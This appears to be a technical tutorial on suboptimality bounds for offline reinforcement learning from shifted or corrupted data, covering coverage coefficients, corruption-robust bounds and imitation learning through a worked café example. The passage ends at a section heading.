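# Suboptimality Guarantees for Policies Learned from Shifted or Corrupted Data

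## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each choice brings some reward and changes the situation for the next choice. Usually, a program learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead learn a rule for acting from a fixed collection of past records, such as hospital files or logs of human driving. This approach suits problems in which experiments are expensive or dangerous. However, the program cannot test an uncertain action by trying it, so the quality of the rule depends on what the records contain and whether they are accurate.

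Learning theory tries to quantify that dependence with the suboptimality gap, which is the expected reward of a chosen comparison rule minus that of the learned rule. Theorems bound this gap from above or below, under assumptions about where the data came from.

### Decisions over one episode

In a café, for example, the *state* is whether the espresso machine is clean or clogged at the start of each hour. The barista's *action* is either to serve customers or to spend the hour rinsing the machine. The *reward* is the share of the hour's orders that the café fills. An *episode* is one three-hour shift, which begins with a clean machine. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, here 3.

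| State | Action | Reward | Chance of a clean machine next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | serve | 1 | 50% |
| clean | rinse | 0 | 100% |
| clogged | serve | 0.2 | 0% |
| clogged | rinse | 0 | 100% |

A process like this is called a Markov decision process (MDP), meaning that the reward and next state depend on the past only through the current state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action, and may change from one step to the next. Its *expected return* is the total reward of an episode, averaged over the randomness in the process and the policy.

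Two functions keep track of how much reward is still to come. The *value function* $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$. The *action-value function* $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have done, and $\pi$ takes over afterwards. The Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, ties them together:

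$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V_{H+1}^\pi = 0,$$

where $r_h$ is the expected reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s$. One solves it backwards. Take the policy of always serving. The last hour is worth 1 with a clean machine and 0.2 with a clogged one. The second hour is therefore worth $1 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1.6$ from a clean start and $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$ from a clogged one, and the whole shift comes to $1 + 0.5 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 2.0$.

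The same recursion finds the best policy if one picks the action with the largest action value in every state. This policy differs from always serving in only one decision: it rinses when the machine is clogged in the second hour. Rinsing then has a value of 1 (no reward in that hour and 1 in the next), while serving has a value of 0.4. This change raises the expected return to 2.3, so always serving has a gap of 0.3. Rinsing in the third hour would be pointless because no hour follows it.

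A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of time it spends in each state-action pair. The best policy spends 75% of its hours serving from a clean machine, about 17% rinsing a clogged one and about 8% serving from a clogged one. Weighting the rewards by these shares and multiplying by $H$ gives its return of 2.3. Occupancy and reward together determine the return, so much of the theory compares one distribution over state-action pairs with another.

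### Records in place of trials

No learning is needed if the table above is known, but an offline learner has only a log of $N$ records of the form (state, action, reward, next state). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, model the clean log as $N$ independent draws. Each state-action pair comes from a fixed *data distribution* $\nu$, and the reward and next state then follow from the true process. The distribution $\nu$ reflects the habits of whoever kept the log. Suppose the café's staff mostly served and seldom rinsed.

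| State and action | Share of the log ($\nu$) | Occupancy, always serving | Occupancy, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean, serve | 60% | 58% | 75% |
| clean, rinse | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| clogged, serve | 34% | 42% | 8% |
| clogged, rinse | 1% | 0% | 17% |

Of the 1,000 records, about ten bear directly on the one decision where the best policy differs from always serving. A learner with access to the machine would rinse it a few dozen times and observe the results, but an offline learner has only those ten records to go on.

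Assuming independent draws is a simplification, because real logs usually consist of whole episodes in which each record begins where the previous one ended. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, make this assumption to simplify the exposition and note that the analysis often extends to a single long trajectory. The assumption can matter, though. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, lists a combination of conditions under which a reasonable amount of data is enough if the log consists of whole episodes, but learning can be intractable if it doesn't.

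*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) defines a weaker requirement on the log, called compliance. Given the state and the action, the recorded reward and next state must come from the same process in which the policy will later be judged. The staff may have chosen their actions in any way, even if they changed their habits halfway through or acted out of malice.

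### Features and the linear MDP

A learner can keep a separate estimate for every state-action pair in a small problem, such as running a coffee machine. In large problems, however, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that a learner never visits most states. *Function approximation* addresses this by expressing values through a formula with a limited number of parameters, so that records about one situation provide information about others.

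Most of the exact results concern the *linear MDP*. Here a known feature map $\phi$ turns each state-action pair into a vector of $d$ numbers, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities $P_h$ are linear in that vector:

$$r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta_h, \qquad P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mu_h(s').$$

The learner knows $\phi$ but neither $\theta_h$ nor $\mu_h$. By convention $\phi(s,a)$ has length at most 1, while $\theta_h$ and the total of $\mu_h$ over all next states have length at most $\sqrt{d}$. Putting both formulas into the Bellman equation gives, for a finite set of states,

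$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \Big( \theta_h + \sum_{s'} \mu_h(s')\, V_{h+1}^\pi(s') \Big).$$

So the action values of every policy are linear in the features, and estimating them means estimating $d$ numbers per step. This linearity comes from the environment, so it holds even when the policy itself is not linear.

The *tabular* case, in which every state-action pair has its own entry, is a linear MDP with $d$ equal to the number of pairs. Here $\phi(s,a)$ has a 1 in the position for $(s,a)$ and 0 everywhere else, $\theta_h$ is the list of rewards, and $\mu_h(s')$ is the list of probabilities of moving to $s'$ from each pair. For the café, $d = 4$.

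But the café can also be modeled with $d = 3$. Rinsing has the same consequences whether the machine is clean or clogged, so the two rinsing pairs can share a feature. The 5% of the log in which someone rinsed a clean machine then counts as evidence about clogged ones, which raises the number of relevant records from ten to sixty. Function approximation is appealing because it shares data in this way. But if rinsing often fails on a clogged machine, the fifty clean-machine records bias the estimate, and collecting more of them does not help. For learning by trial and error, Jin and colleagues bound the effect of an environment that is only nearly linear by an extra term that grows in proportion to the number of steps, so its average per step does not shrink. The linear MDP is best regarded as an idealized case that can be solved, and Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*,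 warns against applying its bounds to features from an arbitrary deep network, where the linearity assumption fails and the bounds give false confidence.

### Where training data and deployment come apart

**Thin coverage.** Even if every record is accurate, the learned policy may visit state-action pairs that rarely appear in the data. The café's best policy spends 17% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the log. Concentrability coefficients measure this mismatch, as does the relative condition number in linear MDPs.

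Some records in the dataset may have been altered, through malice or a fault. One measure of this corruption is the contamination fraction $\varepsilon$, the share of records that an adversary may have replaced. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) uses another measure, the cumulative corruption $\zeta$, which adds up the size of the changes over the whole dataset.

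The environment may change after the data is collected. The log may have been accurate and ample when the staff wrote it, but the machine may since have moved to a town with harder water. If a clean machine now clogs in 80% of serving hours instead of 50%, the return of the formerly best policy drops from 2.3 to about 2.07. The change is measured by the radius of a set of transition probabilities around those of the training environment. Chen and colleagues judge a policy by its worst return over such a set.

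A dataset can comply and still have thin coverage, but one with false records or from a changed environment does not comply. More data from the same source eventually fixes thin coverage, as long as $\nu$ gives the neglected pair nonzero probability. It does not fix a log in which a constant share of the entries is false, or one recorded on a machine that has since been replaced. Thin coverage also makes false records more harmful, because someone who can alter 1% of the café's log can rewrite essentially every record of rinsing a clogged machine.

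### How to read an upper bound

A typical guarantee has the form "with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most such-and-such". A simple one, which Chen and colleagues prove in full, concerns a problem with one state and one step. The learner chooses among $A$ actions whose mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the log holds $N$ rewards blurred by standard Gaussian noise. Write $C^\star$ for 1 divided by the probability that a record shows the best action. If $N \ge 8\,C^\star \log(2/\delta)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ a particular cautious selection rule has

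$$\text{gap} \le 4\sqrt{\frac{C^\star \log(4A/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The probability refers to the draw of the dataset. If a great many cafés with identical machines and habits each ran the same algorithm on their own log, at most a fraction $\delta$ of them would end up with a gap above the bound. A café cannot tell from the theorem whether it is one of them. And because the gap is an average over episodes, a policy with a small gap can still do very badly on a given day.

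With two actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and half of the records expected to show the better action, the bound is 1.27 for 100 records, 0.40 for 1,000 and 0.13 for 10,000. The bound for 100 records is *vacuous* because mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1. If the better action accounts for only 1% of the data, the bound is still 0.90 with 10,000 records. A large bound does not imply that the algorithm does badly, since the actual gap may be much smaller.

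Theorists often fix a tolerance for suboptimality and ask how many records are needed to meet it. This is called the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) form. Steier argues for it in settings where mistakes are serious, such as learning a policy from hospital records, because good average performance is not a sufficient guarantee there.

### How to read a minimax lower bound

An upper bound limits one algorithm's suboptimality in every environment in some class. A minimax lower bound means that every algorithm has at least that much suboptimality in some environment in the class, though which environment may depend on the algorithm.

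Suppose the café's log had no record of anyone rinsing a clogged machine. It could then have come from either of two cafés that are identical except that rinsing unclogs the machine in one and not in the other. Their logs are statistically identical. A policy that never rinses loses 0.3 in the café where rinsing works, and a policy that rinses a clogged machine in the second hour loses 0.1 in the café where it doesn't. Rinsing with probability 3/4 loses 0.075 on average in either café, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller average loss in both, even with a million records. The name "minimax" comes from this calculation, which takes the minimum over algorithms of the maximum loss over environments.

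A bound like that depends on the class of environments as much as on the data. Assuming the three-feature model, in which rinsing works equally well in both states, rules out the second café and removes the 0.075. A lower bound also describes the worst case, so it shows that a general guarantee is impossible, but not that a particular deployment will suffer the loss.

In practice, proofs use environments whose data are nearly, but not exactly, alike. The similarity is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how easily data distinguish two distributions. If the divergence between the distributions of the two possible datasets is at most $\beta$, then, by a version of Fano's lemma that Chen and colleagues give, any test for telling the environments apart errs in at least one of them with probability at least $\max\{\tfrac14 e^{-\beta},\, \tfrac12(1-\sqrt{\beta/2})\}$.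 At $\beta = 0$ this bound is one half, the error rate of random guessing. The rest of the proof is choosing the environments so that a wrong guess loses a lot of reward.

An algorithm is *minimax optimal* when its upper bound matches a lower bound, so no algorithm can have a better worst case without stronger assumptions. Such algorithms exist for offline learning from clean data with finitely many states and actions. If there are $S$ states, the tolerance is $\tau$, and $C^\star$ now denotes a coverage coefficient of the log, then about $H^3 S C^\star / \tau^2$ logged episodes are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary, up to logarithmic factors.

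Corrupted data imposes a different kind of lower bound on the suboptimality gap, one that does not depend on the number of records. Zhang and colleagues prove that when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records is altered, for every algorithm there is a linear MDP on which its gap is at least of order $dH\varepsilon$ with probability at least 3/4.

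## What the suboptimality gap measures and how prediction errors enter it

For a learned policy $\hat\pi$ and a comparator policy $\tilde\pi$, the suboptimality gap is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_1^{\tilde\pi}(s_1) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\big],$$

where the average runs over the first state of an episode. Both values refer to the true environment, even when the training records are false.

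Much of the theory takes the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ as the comparator, but Zhang and colleagues allow any policy. The gap can then be negative. Measured against always serving, the café's best policy has a gap of $2.0 - 2.3 = -0.3$. A small gap also means less when the comparator is weak, because the comparator's own shortfall comes on top:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi,\pi^\star) = \mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi) + \mathrm{SubOpt}(\tilde\pi,\pi^\star).$$

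A weaker comparator can be useful because the log may cover it better. The café's log has many records of serving but only about ten of rinsing a clogged machine, so a theorem needs much less data to guarantee performance close to that of always serving than to guarantee performance close to that of the best policy. If a guarantee holds for every comparator at once, we can choose the one with the smallest sum of bound and shortfall.

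### Regret and action gaps

In online learning, where the learner acts while it learns, the usual measure is cumulative regret, which Chen and colleagues define as the reward an optimal policy would have collected over the whole learning period minus the reward the learner collected. If a barista always serves for 100 shifts and then discovers the best policy, her regret stays at $100 \times 0.3 = 30$, while the gap of her current policy is zero from shift 101 onward. An offline learner that settles on always serving has a gap of 0.3 on every shift. The average regret per episode equals the expected gap of a policy drawn at random from those the learner used. Papers on imitation often call the gap "regret", which can cause confusion.

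The *action gap* is the difference in optimal action value between the best and second-best actions in a state, so it depends on the environment and not on any policy. With a clogged machine in the second hour, rinsing has a value of 1 and serving has a value of 0.4, so the action gap is 0.6. A small action gap makes the better action hard to identify, but it also means that choosing the second-best action loses little value.

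Always serving makes this mistake. Under this policy, the machine is clogged in the second hour half of the time, and serving then loses 0.6, so the suboptimality gap is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. The same calculation works in general.

### The performance difference identity

Let $J_t$ be the expected return of a hybrid that follows $\hat\pi$ for the first $t$ steps and $\tilde\pi$ afterwards. Then $J_0$ is the comparator's return, $J_H$ is the learned policy's, and the gap is a sum of small changes:

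$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi) = J_0 - J_H = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(J_{h-1} - J_h\big).$$

The hybrids behind $J_{h-1}$ and $J_h$ behave identically before step $h$, so they arrive there with the same distribution of states, namely that of $\hat\pi$. At step $h$ one of them acts like the comparator and the other like the learned policy. From step $h+1$ on, both follow the comparator. Their returns therefore differ only by the cost of one substituted action:

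$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[V_h^{\tilde\pi}(s_h) - Q_h^{\tilde\pi}(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}$ means that $\hat\pi$ generates the states and actions. If the learned policy always serves and the comparator is the best policy, the four hybrids return 2.3, 2.3, 2.0 and 2.0, so the entire loss of 0.3 comes from the second hour. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses the same chain of hybrids in a proof discussed below.

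Running the hybrids in the opposite order, with the comparator first and the learned policy afterwards, gives a mirror image:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[Q_h^{\hat\pi}(s_h,a_h) - V_h^{\hat\pi}(s_h)\big].$$

Both expressions for the gap are exact. One weights mistakes by how often the learned policy visits each state and measures their effect as if the comparator took over afterwards. The other weights them by how often the comparator visits each state and measures their effect as if the learned policy continued. The choice between them matters a good deal for imitation.

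### From Bellman errors to the gap

An offline learner has only estimates of these values. Value iteration produces them backwards from the last step. At each step a regression predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, which gives an estimate $\hat Q_h(s,a)$. The learned policy takes the action with the largest estimate, and that largest estimate becomes $\hat V_h(s)$. The *Bellman error* is what the regression gets wrong at one step:

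$$b_h(s,a) = \hat Q_h(s,a) - \Big(r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big]\Big).$$

Now take any policy $\pi$ and add up the Bellman errors along its episodes. The estimates at successive steps cancel, except where $\pi$ passes over the action with the largest estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_1(s_1) - V_1^{\pi}(s_1)\big] = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[b_h(s_h,a_h)\big] + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat V_h(s_h) - \hat Q_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

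The last sum is zero for the learned policy, which always takes the action with the largest estimate, and it cannot be negative for the comparator. Subtracting the comparator's version of the equation from the learned policy's leaves

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi) \le \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[b_h\big] - \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[b_h\big] \le 2H \max_{s,a,h} |b_h(s,a)|.$$

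Zhang and colleagues start from the bound with $2H$ when the data cover every direction in feature space. In a linear MDP, where feature vectors have length at most 1, the Bellman error at step $h$ is at most the distance between the estimated and correct weight vectors. Bounding the gap therefore reduces to an ordinary regression problem at each of the $H$ steps.

The middle expression is more informative than the $2H$ bound because it shows which errors do harm. Overestimates are harmful at the state-action pairs that the learned policy visits, and underestimates are harmful at those that the comparator visits. Errors at pairs that neither policy visits are harmless. Pessimism lowers the estimates to remove the harm from overestimates.

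### Why a small average error is not enough

Regression on a log keeps the average error over the log small, but the bound uses a different average. Suppose eight of the café's ten records of rinsing a clogged machine wrongly show it still clogged afterwards, and every other estimate is exact. The learner then estimates that rinsing works 20% of the time and has a value of $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$ in the second hour, when the true value is 1. Serving has a value of 0.4, so the learned policy always serves and has a gap of 0.3.

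The absolute Bellman error, averaged over the three hours and the log, is only about 0.005, because rinsing a clogged machine makes up 1% of the records. But the best policy rinses a clogged machine in half of all second hours, so the error of 0.64 there contributes 0.32 when weighted by that policy's visits. This is a tight bound on the true gap of 0.3. The $2H$ bound is 5.76, which is more than a three-hour shift could lose. It is so large because it uses the worst Bellman error, 0.96, which occurs at a clogged machine in the first hour, even though no shift starts with a clogged machine.

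One way to get from an average error to a worst-case error is to assume *uniform coverage*, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of the data's feature second-moment matrix $\Sigma_\nu$ is at least $\xi$. If $\Delta w$ is the error in the weight vector, the mean squared prediction error over the data is

$$\Delta w^\top \Sigma_\nu\, \Delta w \ge \xi\, \|\Delta w\|^2,$$

so no prediction is off by more than $1/\sqrt{\xi}$ times the root-mean-square error. In the four-feature model of the café, $\xi$ is the share of the rarest pair, 0.01, and the factor is 10. The second hour attains it exactly, with a root-mean-square error of 0.064 and a largest error of 0.64.

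The other way is to compare the data distribution with the states that particular policies visit. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares guarantees for several algorithms in problems without a fixed horizon, where later rewards count for less. Every bound multiplies the average error under the data distribution by a power of the effective horizon and by a concentrability constant, which measures how much the data distribution differs from the states the relevant policies visit. This constant can be infinite, in which case the bound guarantees nothing even if the average error is tiny.

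### Imitation as the simplest case

Imitation learning does not use value estimates. The learner tries to reproduce an expert's recorded actions and may not see any rewards. The comparator is that expert. In *behavior cloning*, the simplest method, the learner fits a classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state.

Let $\eta$ be the probability that the learned policy and a deterministic expert choose different actions, averaged over the states that the expert visits. In the version of the identity weighted by the comparator's visits, a step contributes nothing where the two agree. Where they disagree, it contributes at most $H$ if each reward lies between 0 and 1. Summing over $H$ steps gives

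$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi,\pi_{\text{expert}}) \le H^2\eta.$$

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, established this quadratic growth and gave an example that attains it. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, restate the example with three states. The expert's action in the start state leads to a second state, where the expert spends the rest of the episode. The wrong action leads to a third state, which the expert never visits. The reward at each step is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other.

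Let the learned policy choose wrongly in the start state with probability $\eta H$, always correctly in the second state and always wrongly in the third. The start state accounts for one of the $H$ steps, so the error rate on the expert's states is $\eta$. But with probability $\eta H$ the policy loses all $H$ rewards, so its expected loss is $H^2\eta$. With 100 steps and a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time, the expected loss is 10 rewards per episode. If a mistake had no effect on later states, it would be 0.1.

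Errors need not compound that severely. Ross and colleagues describe Matti Kääriäinen's sequence prediction problem, in which a program predicts each output from the previous one. With the same error rate and length, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, and the total never exceeds about half the sequence's length. Brantley and colleagues ran the three-state example 500 times with horizons of up to 500 steps and 1, 5 or 10 demonstrations. Cloning did well on average, but some runs ended with very large losses, especially with few demonstrations. The quadratic bound describes those runs better than it describes typical runs.

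If a randomized expert flips a coin between two equally good actions, a deterministic imitator disagrees with it at least half of the time but loses nothing. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire prove that with classification error $\eta$ and rewards of at most 1, the loss relative to an arbitrary expert is at most $2\sqrt{\eta}\,H^2$. They also prove a bound of $4\eta H^3 + \Delta$ for an expert whose own gap to the optimal policy is $\Delta$. The first term of this bound has an extra factor of $H$, but when $\Delta$ is small, halving $\eta$ nearly halves the bound, whereas halving the bound for an arbitrary expert requires a fourfold reduction in $\eta$.

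### Letting the expert correct the learner

The version of the identity weighted by the learned policy's visits suggests a remedy. Let $\eta'$ be the rate of disagreement with the expert on the states the learned policy visits, and let $u$ be the largest loss in return that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then the gap is at most $uH\eta'$. In the three-state example, $u$ is 1 because the expert would act correctly if it reached the third state. $u$ stays small when the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is again quadratic in $H$.

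Cloning does nothing to control $\eta'$, since the demonstrations contain no states that only the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) to control it:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
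4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2.

With unlimited data in each round and a suitable loss function, a number of rounds roughly proportional to $H$ is enough to produce a policy whose error on the states it visits exceeds that of the best single policy for all the collected data by at most order $1/H$. In the three-state example, the expert would correct the policy the first time it reached the third state.

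DAgger is not an offline method, because the learner must act in the real environment and the expert must be available to label the results. Brantley and colleagues remove the need for this labeling. They train several policies on the same demonstrations and penalize actions on which the policies disagree, since they tend to disagree in states the expert never visited. With this penalty, the loss in the three-state example grows only linearly in $H$. But the learner still has to practice in the environment, so a hospital that has only its files can use neither method.

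### When cloning avoids the extra factor

The quadratic bound takes the error rate $\eta$ as given and does not account for how many demonstrations are needed to reach it. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that the extra factor of $H$ can disappear if one counts whole episodes. Their learner minimizes the *log loss*, the negative log-probability that the policy assigns to the expert's recorded actions, summed over the episode.

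A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to a known finite class $\Pi$ of deterministic policies. The learner picks any policy in $\Pi$ that reproduces all $n$ recorded episodes. Let $p$ be the probability that this policy would depart from the expert somewhere in a new episode. A policy with departure probability above $x$ reproduces $n$ episodes with probability at most $(1-x)^n \le e^{-nx}$. Adding this up over the class gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

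$$p \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The learned policy earns the same reward as the expert until it departs from the expert, so the gap is at most $p$ times the largest possible return. This bound is $pH$ if each step can earn up to 1. If the whole episode can earn at most 1, as in a game that ends in a win or a loss, the bound is $p$, with no factor of $H$.

For a million candidate policies, 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, $p$ is at most 1.7%, and the gap is at most 1.7 out of 100. If we knew only that the error rate per step was at most 1.7%, the quadratic bound would be 168, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 100. The quadratic bound is larger because it allows for errors that are spread over as many episodes as possible and each ruin the rest of their episode, whereas the bound on $p$ limits the share of episodes that contain any error.

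The argument depends on using the same rule at every step. If the learner can choose a separate rule from $\Pi$ for each of the 100 steps, the class has $|\Pi|^{100}$ members and the logarithm rises from about 17 to about 1,385, which restores the factor of $H$.

### Continuous actions

All of this assumes that the learned policy chooses exactly the expert's action most of the time, which is reasonable for words or chess moves but not for steering angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that $n$ exact samples of an unknown function with slope at most 1 on an interval are enough to learn the function to an error of about $1/n$, yet the worst-case probability of not matching its value exactly remains 1. With continuous actions, $\eta$ is therefore useless as a measure of error, and one must measure how far the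 learned policy's action is from the expert's.

The identity still applies. If the learned policy's action value changes by at most $L$ times the change in the action, the gap is at most $L$ times the total distance between the two policies' actions on the expert's states. But $L$ may grow exponentially with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen even in systems that are *exponentially stable*, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially fast, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it.

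They construct a family of such problems in which a learner can make its error on the expert's states as small as a constant times $n^{-s/k}$, where $s$ and $k$ describe the smoothness and dimension of the regression problem. However, every algorithm that outputs a smooth policy, with or without noise that is the same in all states, has an execution error on some member of the family of at least a constant times

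$$\min\big\{1.05^{H}\, n^{-s/k},\; 1/(ML^2)\big\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ here limit the slope and curvature of the policy. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as to cloning, even if the learner knows the cost function.

The proof sets up two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilizes its own system but would destabilize the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. A smooth policy that matches the demonstrations must therefore destabilize one of the systems, where its small errors grow exponentially. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid this by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

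The bound also does not apply to some other kinds of policy. In *action chunking*, the policy plans several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. A diffusion policy generates actions by gradually refining random noise, so its randomness can vary from state to state. In simulations on the hard system, ordinary cloning had large compounding errors. A diffusion policy did better, and better still with chunks of four or eight actions. But applying no control eventually beat every learned policy, because this system settles down by itself.

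Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavior cloning works if the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out, even in a system that is unstable without the expert's control. Without such data, no algorithm or policy class can in general prevent errors from compounding exponentially when the system may be unstable.

### The parts of a bound

Bounds for offline reinforcement learning combine several kinds of error. For a linear MDP with uniform coverage $\xi$ and a contamination fraction $\varepsilon$, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of the form

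$$\text{gap} \le c\left(\frac{(\sigma+H)\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{\mathrm{poly}(d)}}{\xi\sqrt{N}} + \frac{(\sigma+H)\,H^2\,\varepsilon}{\xi}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in the rewards, $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ is a polynomial in the number of features, and $c$ depends on the allowed failure probability.

| Source of error | Place in the bound | Effect of more records from the same source |
|---|---|---|
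| Sampling | the part with $\sqrt{N}$ | vanishes |
| Corruption | the part with $\varepsilon$ | remains if the altered share stays the same |
| Coverage | the factor $1/\xi$ on both parts | the factor remains, but the sampling error it multiplies vanishes |
| Approximation | absent, because the theorem assumes exact linearity | remains |

Sampling error usually falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many records. It can fall faster when the log comes from an expert. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the rate slows from $1/N$ to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as records of other behavior enter an optimal policy's log. The rate varies because the loss depends on both how much worse a wrong action is and how likely the learner is to choose it. In a problem with one state and one step, if the best action makes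 up more than half of the log, a learner that picks the most common action fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $N$, even though it ignores the rewards.

The corruption part does not depend on $N$. It exceeds the sampling part once the log has more than about $\mathrm{poly}(d)/(H\varepsilon^2)$ records, and further data of the same quality then barely improve the bound. But if an adversary can alter only a fixed number of records, $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the log grows, and both parts go to zero.

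Approximation error comes from a model that cannot represent the truth. Suppose rinsing unclogs a clogged machine only 10% of the time but always leaves a clean machine clean. The learner uses the three-feature model, which does not distinguish between rinsing a clogged machine and rinsing a clean one. Records of rinsing clean machines outnumber records of rinsing clogged ones five to one, so the model estimates that rinsing either machine leaves it clean 85% of the time. The learned policy therefore rinses a clogged machine in the second hour, when serving would be better, and loses 0.06 per shift. The estimate would still be 85% with a million records. A four-feature model removes this error but increases the sampling error, because it has to estimate the effect of rinsing a clogged machine from 1% of the log instead of 6%.

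Thin coverage magnifies the other errors, and more data can compensate for it only when the problem is limited sampling. If the log can never contain an action that the comparator takes, such as rinsing a clogged machine, then in the tabular case $\xi$ is zero and the bound is infinite for every $N$.

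## Concentrability and relative condition numbers as measures of coverage

In the café example, an average error of 0.005 over the log turned into a loss of 0.3 because the best policy rinses clogged machines far more often than the staff did. A coverage coefficient limits how much larger the average error can be under a policy than over the log. Uniform coverage fails if the data miss any direction of feature space, even one that no sensible policy would use. Other coefficients require less of the data, and they differ in which policies the data must cover and whether they account for the features.

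### Changing the distribution

Let $d^\pi$ be the occupancy measure of a policy and let $g(s,a) \ge 0$ be the size of an error. Multiplying and dividing by $\nu$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[g] = \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\,\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}\,g(s,a) \;\le\; C^\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\nu[g], \qquad C^\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}.$$

This step is a *change of measure*, and $C^\pi$ is the concentrability coefficient of the policy $\pi$. Regression keeps the squared error small, so proofs usually apply the step to the squared Bellman error and take the square root, which gives $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|b| \le \sqrt{C^\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\nu[b^2]}$. If the root-mean-square error falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of records, a policy with $C^\pi = 100$ needs 100 times as many records as one with $C^\pi = 1$ for the same guarantee.

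The step also works for a single hour. In the café's second hour, the average error over the log is 0.0064. The best policy's ratio for rinsing a clogged machine is $0.5/0.01 = 50$, so the bound is $50 \times 0.0064 = 0.32$, which equals the contribution found earlier. The inequality is tight here because all the error falls on the pair with the largest ratio. An error in serving from a clean machine would have a smaller average under the best policy than over the log, since the best policy does that in 50% of second hours and it occurs in 60% of those in the log.

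Importance sampling compares the probabilities of whole episodes. It reweights each recorded episode by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show why this goes wrong over long horizons. In a problem with one state and two actions, where the logged actions were chosen by coin flips, a policy that always takes the same action has a ratio of 2 at every step. The ratios multiply, so over 20 steps the weight reaches about a million. Yet a log of moderate size contains enough information about both actions. The ratio of state-action occupancies is only 2, because it takes into account that all the action sequences pass through the same state.

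### Coverage of every policy

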